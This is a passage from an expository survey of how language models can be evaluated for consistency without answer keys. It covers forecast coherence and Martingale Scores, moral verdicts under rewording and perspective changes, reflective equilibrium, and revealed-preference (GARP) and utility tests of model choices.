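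Experiments have generally found that more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019) summarises earlier work as showing benefits both from giving more coherent people more weight and from making each person's answers coherent before combining them. The mathematics of proper scoring rules partly guarantees the second benefit but not the first, so the benefit from weighting is better evidence that coherent people tend to be accurate. Such methods are needed even when the forecasters are experts, because experts may also be incoherent, as *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) points out.

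The main evidence against a link between coherence and accuracy comes from *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016). The researchers surveyed economists at the American Economic Association's 2006 meeting about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The economists estimated how often the test detects a cancer that is present and how often a man who tests positive has cancer. Bayes' rule restricts which pairs of estimates are consistent, and the researchers measured how far each economist departed from it. Economists whose estimates were consistent were, if anything, less accurate about the risk of prostate cancer than those whose estimates were not.

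In an invented example, one economist believes that 20% of men in some group have the cancer, that the test detects 80% of cases, that 40% of men test positive, and that 40% of those who test positive have the cancer. These figures satisfy Bayes' rule, because 0.20 × 0.80 and 0.40 × 0.40 are both 0.16. A second economist believes that 5% have the cancer and 10% test positive, but agrees with the first on the other two figures. These beliefs are also consistent, because 0.05 × 0.80 and 0.10 × 0.40 are both 0.04. At least one of the economists is badly wrong about the risk, but checking their figures against Bayes' rule can't identify which one.

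The survey is not strong evidence that consistency makes people less accurate. An earlier version of the study, *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, called the consistent economists "substantially less accurate", while the published one says only "if anything, less accurate". Economists are also an unusual group, since nearly all have studied probability. One who derived consistent answers from a single wrong figure would do worse than one who remembered each figure separately. Someone who has learned the risk of prostate cancer will get it right whether or not it fits their other answers. Coherence weighting uses many answers from people who differ more in skill, and tests of language models are more like it than like the survey.

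The survey shows that the link between coherence and accuracy can disappear when everyone tested knows the rules of probability. It may also disappear among language models if developers train them to obey those rules.

### Changes of mind and irrelevant context

Some newer measures also need no answer key but do not rely on logical relations between different questions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model's opinion changes as it reasons. A good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expects to move from 60% to 70% after thinking further, it should already have moved. This is the ExpEvidence relation applied over time.

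To apply the idea, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read other models' reasoning and estimate the probability that each seemed to hold before and after a stretch of it. They then fitted the line

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.1 and forecasts that start at 50% stay there on average, those that start at 80% will end at 83% on average, and those that start at 20% will end at 17%. The model moves further towards the side it already favoured, a pattern that He et al. call belief entrenchment.

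They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. Three sets of instructions for each subject gave 54 combinations in which the models reasoned step by step, and the score was positive in 51. The drift was worst for opinions, which have no answer key. The score averaged 0.103 for opinions and 0.037 for forecasts.

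For forecasts, Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. But these were weak forecasters. On the fitted line for step-by-step reasoning, even a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score only slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. For paper reviews, He et al. did not show a link with accuracy. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy by, which is plausible but leaves the measure unproven in the kind of subject where examiners need it most.

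A score of zero can also mislead, because a model that never changes its forecasts scores zero however wrong they are. A positive score shows only that the earlier or the later probability is off. If a model's initial probabilities are too close to 50%, moving them further away improves its forecasts but still produces a positive score.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) test whether irrelevant context changes a model's answers. They put a sentence on the same topic in front of each question. For example, they precede a question about what one singer released in 2019 with a remark that artists may release a record in any year of their career. They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measure how much the two sets differ. Cross-contextual consistency is one minus that difference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

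Wu and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy for individual answers, which comparisons between whole forecasters don't show. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Averaged over 16 models, it was 92% for arithmetic word problems and 82% for short factual questions. A score unrelated to correctness would give 50%. When they instead repeated each question without the extra sentence and counted how often the answers agreed, the figures were 86% and 79%. The models' stated confidence was close to chance, at 53% and 49%.

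But the result was only 60% for school statistics questions, where Wu and colleagues found a cluster of wrong answers that stayed the same whatever sentence came first. Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study by Harsh Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will tend to repeat it however the examiner words the question.

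None of Wu and colleagues' six tests involved forecasting, and all had answer keys. In the Llama and Mistral families, consistency became a better guide to correctness as the models got larger. This is encouraging, but the trend may not continue on questions that no person can answer.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than AI systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes Brier scores from a 2024 benchmark of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading language models. In May 2025, Metaculus published the results of a contest between people and AI systems under the title "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

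The gap has since narrowed. Yuan and colleagues write that systems which search for evidence and reason about it are "now competitive with expert human forecasters". But their experiment did not include any people, and some of the team work for Bridgewater AIA Labs, which has built such a system. Andrews and Sarkar likewise write that groups of models rival groups of people, citing work from 2024 and 2025. The best current systems are therefore probably about as good as skilled human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but there is little evidence that they are better.

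GPT-5.1's score of 0.152 in Yuan and colleagues' test is not comparable with the superforecasters' 0.096 because the questions were different. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, explains that a Brier score means little without a comparison to the base rate, the share of questions that resolve yes. If that share is 10%, someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions, and if it is 50%, someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. A fair comparison requires people and models to answer the same questions on the same day.

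Researchers have so far measured the link between coherence and accuracy only in forecasting models that are roughly at or below the level of skilled people. Long-range benchmarks, such as Paleka and colleagues' set of questions about 2028, will eventually provide a further test, but only for models that answered the questions before the outcomes were known.

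## Moral judgments under rewording and irrelevant changes

Language models often change their verdict on a moral dilemma when someone rewords it, reverses the question or tells the story from another point of view. These changes in verdict are faults on almost any view of ethics, so an examiner can look for them without taking sides on euthanasia or white lies. Other changes in verdict are harder to judge because they are faults only if the detail that caused them is morally irrelevant.

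### What an examiner can demand

People who disagree about assisted suicide can still agree that the verdict on a particular case should not depend on which option comes first in the question. People who doubt that moral questions have correct answers can agree too, because an adviser who recommends telling the truth under one wording and keeping quiet under another has given no usable advice. An examiner can therefore demand the same verdict on a case however it is worded and whatever the order of the options. If the verdicts differ, that doesn't prove one of them is false, as it would for a forecast, but it does show that the two answers don't express a single verdict on the case.

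An examiner may also want a system to treat cases alike unless they differ in a way that matters morally. No two real cases are identical, so the examiner has to judge which differences matter, and can't do that by logic alone. A model that recommends prison for a man and a fine for a woman who committed the same theft looks unfair only because most people think sex is irrelevant to punishment. If one of the thieves were 12, most people would expect different sentences.

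Under the definition in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a coherent policy's verdicts stay the same while the morally relevant features stay the same, and respond when those features change. The second condition is needed because a model that always recommends doing nothing would pass every rewording test.

### One dilemma in four versions

The dilemma below is adapted from one in *Right vs. Right* (2024), which asked models each question with the two actions in both orders. The answers are invented.

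| Version | Question | Answer | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Your brother is cheating on his wife. You must either tell her or keep his secret. Do you tell her? | No | Keep the secret |
| Paraphrase | You know that your brother is being unfaithful to his wife. Your only options are to let her know or to say nothing. Do you let her know? | No | Keep the secret |
| Reversed question | Your brother is cheating on his wife. You must either tell her or keep his secret. Do you keep his secret? | No | Tell her |
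| Irrelevant detail | Your brother is cheating on his wife. You must either tell her or keep his secret. It is a Tuesday. Do you tell her? | Yes | Tell her |

The examiner has to compare the actions the answers recommend, not their wording. The original and the reversed question both got a "no", but those answers conflict, while the reversed question and the Tuesday version got opposite words but agree. Of the six possible pairs, four are violations: the original and the paraphrase each conflict with both the reversed question and the Tuesday version. Reporting four errors would be misleading, since two changed answers account for all of them. The table does not show whether telling or keeping quiet is the better choice.

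The number of violations also depends on the verb in the questions. If they had asked "Should you tell her?" and "Should you keep his secret?", a "no" to both could be consistent, because someone may think that neither is required. That would leave only two violations, between the Tuesday version and each of the two versions in which the model denied any duty to tell. An examiner who wants the reversed question to be a hard constraint should ask which of the two the model would do if it had to choose one.

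### Early experiments

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, ran one of the first large tests, on 28 models. They wrote 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better, such as helping rather than ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. They also wrote 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which both actions break some common moral rule, such as respecting or refusing a relative's wish for assisted suicide. As one might hope, most models followed common sense in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were very uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones, but some were highly sensitive to the form of the question.

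Bonagiri and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, studied open-ended answers, which can't be compared as a simple "yes" or "no". They generated several paraphrases of each moral question and had a model answer each one. They then extracted the rule of thumb behind every answer, such as "people should be honest with their relatives", and measured how far apart the rules were in meaning. A companion paper, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), also found, using 1,000 questions, that the paraphrases were close in meaning but the answers were further apart. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but its answers were still inconsistent.

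A measure of this kind can count answers as contradictory when they differ only in their reasons. "Tell her, because she deserves honesty" and "Tell her, because her health may be at risk" rest on different rules but give the same verdict. Later experiments have mostly compared verdicts instead, and have found that much newer models still change their verdicts.

### The preference for inaction and for "no"

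In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first of four studies, 285 Americans and the four models responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models recommended inaction in the dilemmas more often than people did.

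The group problems show how strong this preference for inaction was. Suppose you hate your job, but it helps many people. Staying is the altruistic choice and requires no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models made the altruistic choice 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were, but about half the time when it required action. People made it about half the time in both cases.

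Cheung and colleagues then reversed their questions. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" has rejected both options. On everyday dilemmas modelled on a Reddit forum, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. Some of these questions reportedly asked whether the writer was in the wrong for doing something, or for not doing it. Answering "no" to both is consistent if either choice is acceptable, so leniency may explain part of the models' gap.

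The bias towards "no" is a fault on any moral view, provided that the questions leave no third option, but the bias towards inaction is a fault only on views that give no moral weight to the difference between acting and not acting. Many people do give it weight, and believe for instance that killing is worse than letting die.

The fourth study traced both biases to chatbot fine-tuning. A version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot had them, but the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who sees one answer at a time cannot notice that it contradicts another.

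Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that such a bias does not reflect a change in moral judgment. He summarises it in a formula for the probability that a model chooses an action:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's leaning towards the action, m is the push from the framing, and s sets how sharply the model decides. The sign of the push depends on the framing. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, a model with no leaning (θ = 0) chooses the action 62% of the time under one framing and 38% under the other, a gap of 24 percentage points. For a model with a strong leaning (θ = 3), the figures are 97% and 92%, a gap of only five points. Flipped verdicts will therefore cluster in close cases even if the bias is the same everywhere. Huang recommends asking under every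 framing to find out what a model values, since one question can't separate θ from m.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views "cannot be upheld". *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests whether moral rankings contain cycles, cites studies in which the order and wording of scenarios also changed human judgments, and considers it unsettled whether the effects are larger in models.

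### The same story from another point of view

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 real disputes from the same kind of Reddit forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited each story in 11 ways. Three were small edits, such as changing the weather. Two retold the story without the forum's jargon, once in the first person and once in the third. The other six added a persuasive remark. Four models then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither. The table shows how often an edit changed the verdict.

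| Model | Small edits | Retellings | Persuasive remarks | Disagreement among three runs of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits did little more than random variation would. This is too kind to the models. The last column counts any disagreement among three runs, while each edited story had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. If a verdict wavers between two categories, a single repeat will differ from the usual verdict only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. For GPT-4.1, that is between 1% and 3%, well below the 7.3% of verdicts that changed after small edits. By this estimate, chance could explain all of the changes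 only for DeepSeek. One of the small edits removed a sentence, however, and some of those sentences may have mattered.

The retellings had a much larger effect, and part of it could be reasonable, because a neutral narrator seems more reliable than a party to the quarrel, who is likely to give a one-sided account. But the first-person retelling kept the same narrator and still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person one. Bad edits are an unlikely explanation, since two reviewers read 100 edited stories and judged that all of them preserved the central conflict. The task instructions may have contributed, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva tailored them to each format.

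They also kept the stories the same and changed only the instructions. Asking models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put instructions for the whole conversation, changed 22.5%. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the sample for this test had equal numbers of each verdict and so contained fewer stories in which the other party is to blame, where models rarely change their verdicts. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample.

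### Models that have to act

Libert and colleagues tested nine newer models in roles where they must act or hold back. In one scenario, an agent that monitors a factory detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. The other scenarios concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and telling a bank's customer what data the bank collects. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts, and raised the stakes in five steps, so that the leak ranged from a contained breach to one that poisons a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each model 100 times on every combination.

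For a single level of the stakes, their stability score amounts to

S = 1 − √[(variance between wordings − variance expected from chance) / 0.30].

The variance measures how much the share of runs in which the model acts differs between wordings. With five wordings, it can be at most 0.30. If a model always acts under two wordings and never under the other three, S is about zero. If it acts in 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of runs, S is 0.72, so a model can score fairly high even when its rate of acting varies by 40 percentage points across wordings.

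Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest spread. At one level of one scenario, the share of runs in which it acted changed by 99 percentage points when only the wording changed. GPT-5.4 reached 97 points, and even the steadiest model, Mistral Large, reached 46. These are each model's worst results out of 15 combinations of scenario and level, so they don't describe typical behaviour. Some models were almost perfectly consistent about the chemical leak but very inconsistent about the bank, so an examiner can't infer from consistency on one dilemma that a model will be consistent on another.

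The models did better when the stakes changed. In 22 of 27 combinations of model and scenario, their answers either shifted almost steadily in one direction as the stakes rose or did not change. On average, the models responded sensibly to a relevant change, but individual answers also depended on the wording.

A model can improve on one consistency check while barely improving on another. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model by rewarding good moral arguments. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on Scherrer and colleagues' high-ambiguity scenarios, compared with 6.6% after. They also presented everyday conflicts from each party's perspective. The model sided with the person telling the story in both versions in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.

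### Deciding which differences matter

People with different moral views can disagree about whether a pattern of answers is discriminatory. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that anti-discrimination law covers. Across 50,400 trials, every model showed significant biases, and open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. Those preferences are a violation if group membership should never count, but they may be just if past disadvantage deserves compensation.

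*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) varied the people in 640 dilemmas by age, sex, fitness and social status. Few would defend favouring an athlete over an unfit person, but many think it matters whether a victim is a child. The paper also varied whether the models gave their reasoning before or after their decision. That order should not change the choice on any moral view.

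Testing whether a model ignores morally irrelevant details requires a moral judgment about which details are irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories or pictures, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. They excluded stories about events like a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. With the remaining unpleasant stories, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule fell by more than 30% on average in low-ambiguity scenarios. GPT-4.1 was much steadier, with no significant effect in two of the three sets of questions.

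An examiner can instead use an ethical theory to decide which changes are relevant. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) had three small open models answer questions from the standpoint of one ethical school at a time, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions only by their outcomes. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Up to 78% of the pairs were contradictory, depending on the school and scenario. But the three questions about each scenario stressed slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been legitimate.

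The standard can also come from the model. In the example of the unfaithful brother, the examiner could ask in a separate session whether the wife's income affects what you should do. If the answer is no, but the model recommends telling a rich wife and not a poor one, its three answers are inconsistent. They are inconsistent whether or not income matters, so the examiner doesn't need a moral view of their own. But a model with bad standards will pass if it applies them consistently.

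### When a changed verdict is not a fault

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. Of the answers, 41.5% were yes, 30.7% were no, and most of the rest avoided a clear answer. The wording never changed, so it can't explain the split. Uncertainty about which option is right might explain it. But an uncertain model would give better advice by expressing that uncertainty every time than by confidently giving opposite answers on different days. Examiners should therefore let models answer that a case is close, and treat consistent hedging as a consistent answer.

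A model may also be nearly indifferent between the options. If telling the wife and keeping quiet are about equally good, it is not irrational to choose one today and the other tomorrow. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that order matters most in close comparisons. When a larger Gemma model judged which of two arguments was better, reversing their order changed its choice in 16.6% of pairs that people rated about equal and 2.6% of pairs where people strongly preferred one.

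A model that is nearly indifferent between acting and not acting can have the same average as one that is sensitive to wording. Suppose one model acts in 40% of runs under each of five wordings, while another always acts under two and never under the other three, so both act 40% of the time overall. Only the second is responding to the wording, and an examiner can tell them apart by running each version repeatedly. Libert and colleagues also mark down the first model, on the principle that an agent should not treat indistinguishable cases in opposite ways. That principle is reasonable for a bank's customer service, but it is an extra moral requirement. A hospital, for example, may hold a lottery for its last doses of a drug because the patients have equal claims.

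Finally, an added detail may be morally relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds consequences, emotional content or relationships to dilemmas, and on many moral views some of these should change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate edits that preserve a dilemma from those that may add evidence, and put their persuasive remarks in the second group. In one story, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three models changed their verdict to blame him. The remark adds nothing about what he did, but it may be evidence of his attitude. Before counting such a change as a violation, an examiner should ask people who disagree about the verdict whether the detail could matter. If some of them think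 it could, the requirement that the verdict stay the same is only a soft constraint.

### Reflective equilibrium

A violation shows that something has to change, but not what. The philosopher John Rawls described a way to decide, which he called reflective equilibrium. One starts with verdicts on particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems less secure until the verdicts and principles fit together.

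Suppose someone is confident that you should tell your brother's wife about his affair, because people are entitled to know facts that could change major decisions about their lives. This principle implies that a doctor who hears of an affair from a patient should tell the patient's wife, which seems wrong. One could accept that verdict or limit the principle to facts not learned in confidence. But if your brother told you about the affair only after you had promised to keep it secret, the narrower principle no longer supports telling his wife. One must then give up the original verdict or revise the principle again, and the process continues until nothing conflicts. Any verdict or principle can be revised along the way. In the wider version of the method, the result must also fit the best arguments for rival moral theories and what is known about people and society.

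In choosing starting points for moral theory, Rawls set aside verdicts that people make with little confidence, when they are upset or when they stand to gain. Verdicts that change with the order of the options are similarly unreliable starting points, and consistency checks can help identify them.

Unlike repairing incoherent probabilities, this kind of revision is not guaranteed to improve accuracy, because ethics has no agreed scoring rule. Nobody can show that removing a contradiction has brought the verdicts closer to the truth, if there is one. Two careful people who start from different verdicts may end with different principles, and a bigot may also reach an equilibrium between verdicts and principles.

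### The particularist objection

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that morality depends on general principles. They argue that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, for example, but a torturer's pleasure in his work makes the torture worse. If they are right, a judge who gives the same feature different weight in two cases may be judging both correctly, and an examiner who demands one rule for both could push the judge into a mistake.

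The objection does not affect the most basic checks. Particularists can agree that two descriptions of one case call for one verdict, so a model that changes its answer when the options are reordered still fails. The objection is a serious problem for checks that take a judgment about which features matter in one case and apply it to another. Even a check that makes one feature steadily worse can run into this problem. In Libert and colleagues' scenario about the elderly customer, the upgrade is plausibly helpful at a low price and harmful at a high one, so the reason for recommending it disappears as the price rises. Their check allows the verdict to reverse once but not to switch back and forth.

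An examiner can accommodate particularists by judging relevance separately for each pair of cases, though this takes much more work. Preventing particularism from becoming an excuse for inconsistent verdicts is harder, since any two cases differ somehow and a fluent model can always generate an argument that the difference mattered. The examiner can make this harder to do by asking which details matter before requesting any verdicts, and by testing the model's explanation on further cases. If the model's explanation for telling the first wife and not the second is that only the first had children, giving the second wife children should change its verdict. A particularist can reply that children may matter in one marriage and not in another. But if a model gives this reply every time, the examiner has no way to predict its next verdict, which is a good reason not to rely on it, even if each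 of its verdicts could be defended.

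## Whether preferences between outcomes fit together

An examiner can test a system's values by offering it a series of choices and checking whether any single ranking of the outcomes fits everything it chose. The examiner doesn't need to know which outcomes are best.

### Cycles and money pumps

The most basic requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Suppose an assistant is choosing a flat for a client. A is small and 20 minutes from work, B is medium-sized and 30 minutes away, and C is large and 40 minutes away. The assistant treats a ten-minute difference as trivial and chooses the larger flat, so it prefers B to A and C to B. But it treats a 20-minute difference as important, so it prefers A to C. Each choice has a sensible reason, but no set of scores can represent all three, because C would have to score higher than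 B, B higher than A, and A higher than C.

A cycle like this makes the assistant vulnerable to a money pump, which is the equivalent for preferences of a Dutch book. If the client has flat A and the assistant will pay $50 for any swap it prefers, a letting agent can move the client from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The client ends up in the original flat and $150 poorer. An assistant that notices the pattern can refuse the last swap, but then it isn't acting on its preference for A over C.

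Language models' choices vary, so an examiner needs a rule for what counts as a preference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse, such as physical harm or disloyalty. None of them reasoned before answering. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. Each set compared violations of seven moral principles in all 21 possible pairs. If the more probable answer counts as the preference, 36 of the 60 sets gave a ranking without cycles. Random choices would do this in about one set in 400, so the models' choices clearly had some structure. But only eight sets passed when the model had to make every choice with a probability of at least 90%.

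Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the particular cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, it changed whether there was a ranking at all. Testing only one order can be very misleading, because a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking that turns upside down when the order is reversed. One of Grok's rankings was almost completely inverted in this way.

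Averaging the two orders can hide the problem, as these invented probabilities show:

| Judgment | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The choices form a cycle under each order, but their averages give the ranking A, B, C. In the experiment, averaging across all 12 sets produced almost the same ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad.

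### The budget test

Economists have a more demanding test, in which the chooser receives a budget and a list of prices and picks a basket of goods. That one choice reveals a preference for the chosen basket over every other basket the chooser could have bought within the budget. If x is revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is also revealed preferred to z.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the chooser picked y. In the following invented example, a model with $12 to spend breaks this rule.

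| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Basket chosen | Its cost | Cost of the other round's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 meat, 2 tomatoes | $12 | $9 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 meat, 5 tomatoes | $12 | $9 |

In round 1, the model could have bought the tomato-heavy basket and had $3 left for more food, but it chose the meat-heavy one. In round 2, it did the opposite. If it always prefers more food to less, it must prefer each basket to the other, which is impossible.

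Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, shows that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function fits them. A utility function gives every basket a score, and it fits if each chosen basket has the highest score the budget allowed. Andrews sets out the calculation that decides the matter. For each round t, the examiner looks for a score uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of rounds

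uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at round t's prices).

In the example, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

The usual measure of how badly choices violate GARP is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. The examiner hypothetically shrinks every budget by the same proportion, so that the chooser could have afforded fewer baskets, and finds the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, they disappear when the budget falls from $12 to $9, so the index is 9/12, or 0.75. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1.

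Andrews points out that choices can also score 1 while breaking GARP. Suppose the model had chosen four of each food in round 2. That basket costs $12 in both rounds, so the model could just have afforded it in round 1, when it chose the meat-heavy basket. In round 2 it passed up the meat-heavy basket at $9. The choices still contradict each other, but the slightest cut in the budgets removes the contradiction. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties practically impossible. An examiner can also calculate what a trader could earn from the model. The trader would buy the meat-heavy basket for $9 at round 2's prices and sell it to the model for $12 in round 1, then buy and sell the other basket for $12, making $3. This measure has the drawback that it can jump after a tiny change in a choice.

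Andrews proposes giving a language model many randomly generated budgets, for groceries, retirement savings or its own time, and testing whether its choices are consistent. As with de Finetti's theorem for probabilities, a model that passes would also pass any other test of whether those choices maximise some utility function. He also describes a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito of whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can together explain someone's investments. A model might state coherent probabilities and rank outcomes consistently but ignore those probabilities when it invests. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

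### What budget tests have found

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the budget test on GPT-3.5-turbo in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes or money now and money in a month. Across 100 repetitions in each of four domains, its average index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. Almost all simulated choosers that picked at random violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck.

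However, a chooser can satisfy GARP perfectly with a simple rule, such as always spending half its points on each good, whatever the prices. GPT-3.5's estimated preferences imply that it did a little more than this, spending more on whichever good was cheaper. But its consistency depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average index fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, depending on the domain. Offering 11 ready-made baskets reduced it to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores fell by less. Newer models are also sensitive to context. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models expert roles, such as biotechnology specialist, made them break GARP more often.

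*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) extended the method to ethics. Seror asked 39 models how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to pick one of 100 sets of answers. All the sets met a budget-like constraint, so moving one answer closer to the model's ideal could mean moving another further away.

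Seven of the 39 models had a higher index than 95% of simulated random choosers facing the same options. Chance alone would produce about two such models, so there is some evidence of stable preferences, but not much. The lowest index among the seven was 0.333. Seror notes that the random selection of options may have forced even a consistent model into contradictions. One of the seven, a Llama model with a billion parameters, had answered 0 to every question when it could choose any answer.

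### Do larger models have coherent utilities?

The strongest claim for coherent values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers and fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness:

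probability of choosing A over B = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

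In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test this conclusion more stringently. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of 146 ladders. They then compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options half the time.

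For each ladder and statement, the share of trials in which the model chose the rung should never fall as the rungs improve. A model would fail if it chose an outcome in 50% of trials but a better version in only 48%. On average, 59.5% of these seven-point curves passed. The table shows the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
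|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

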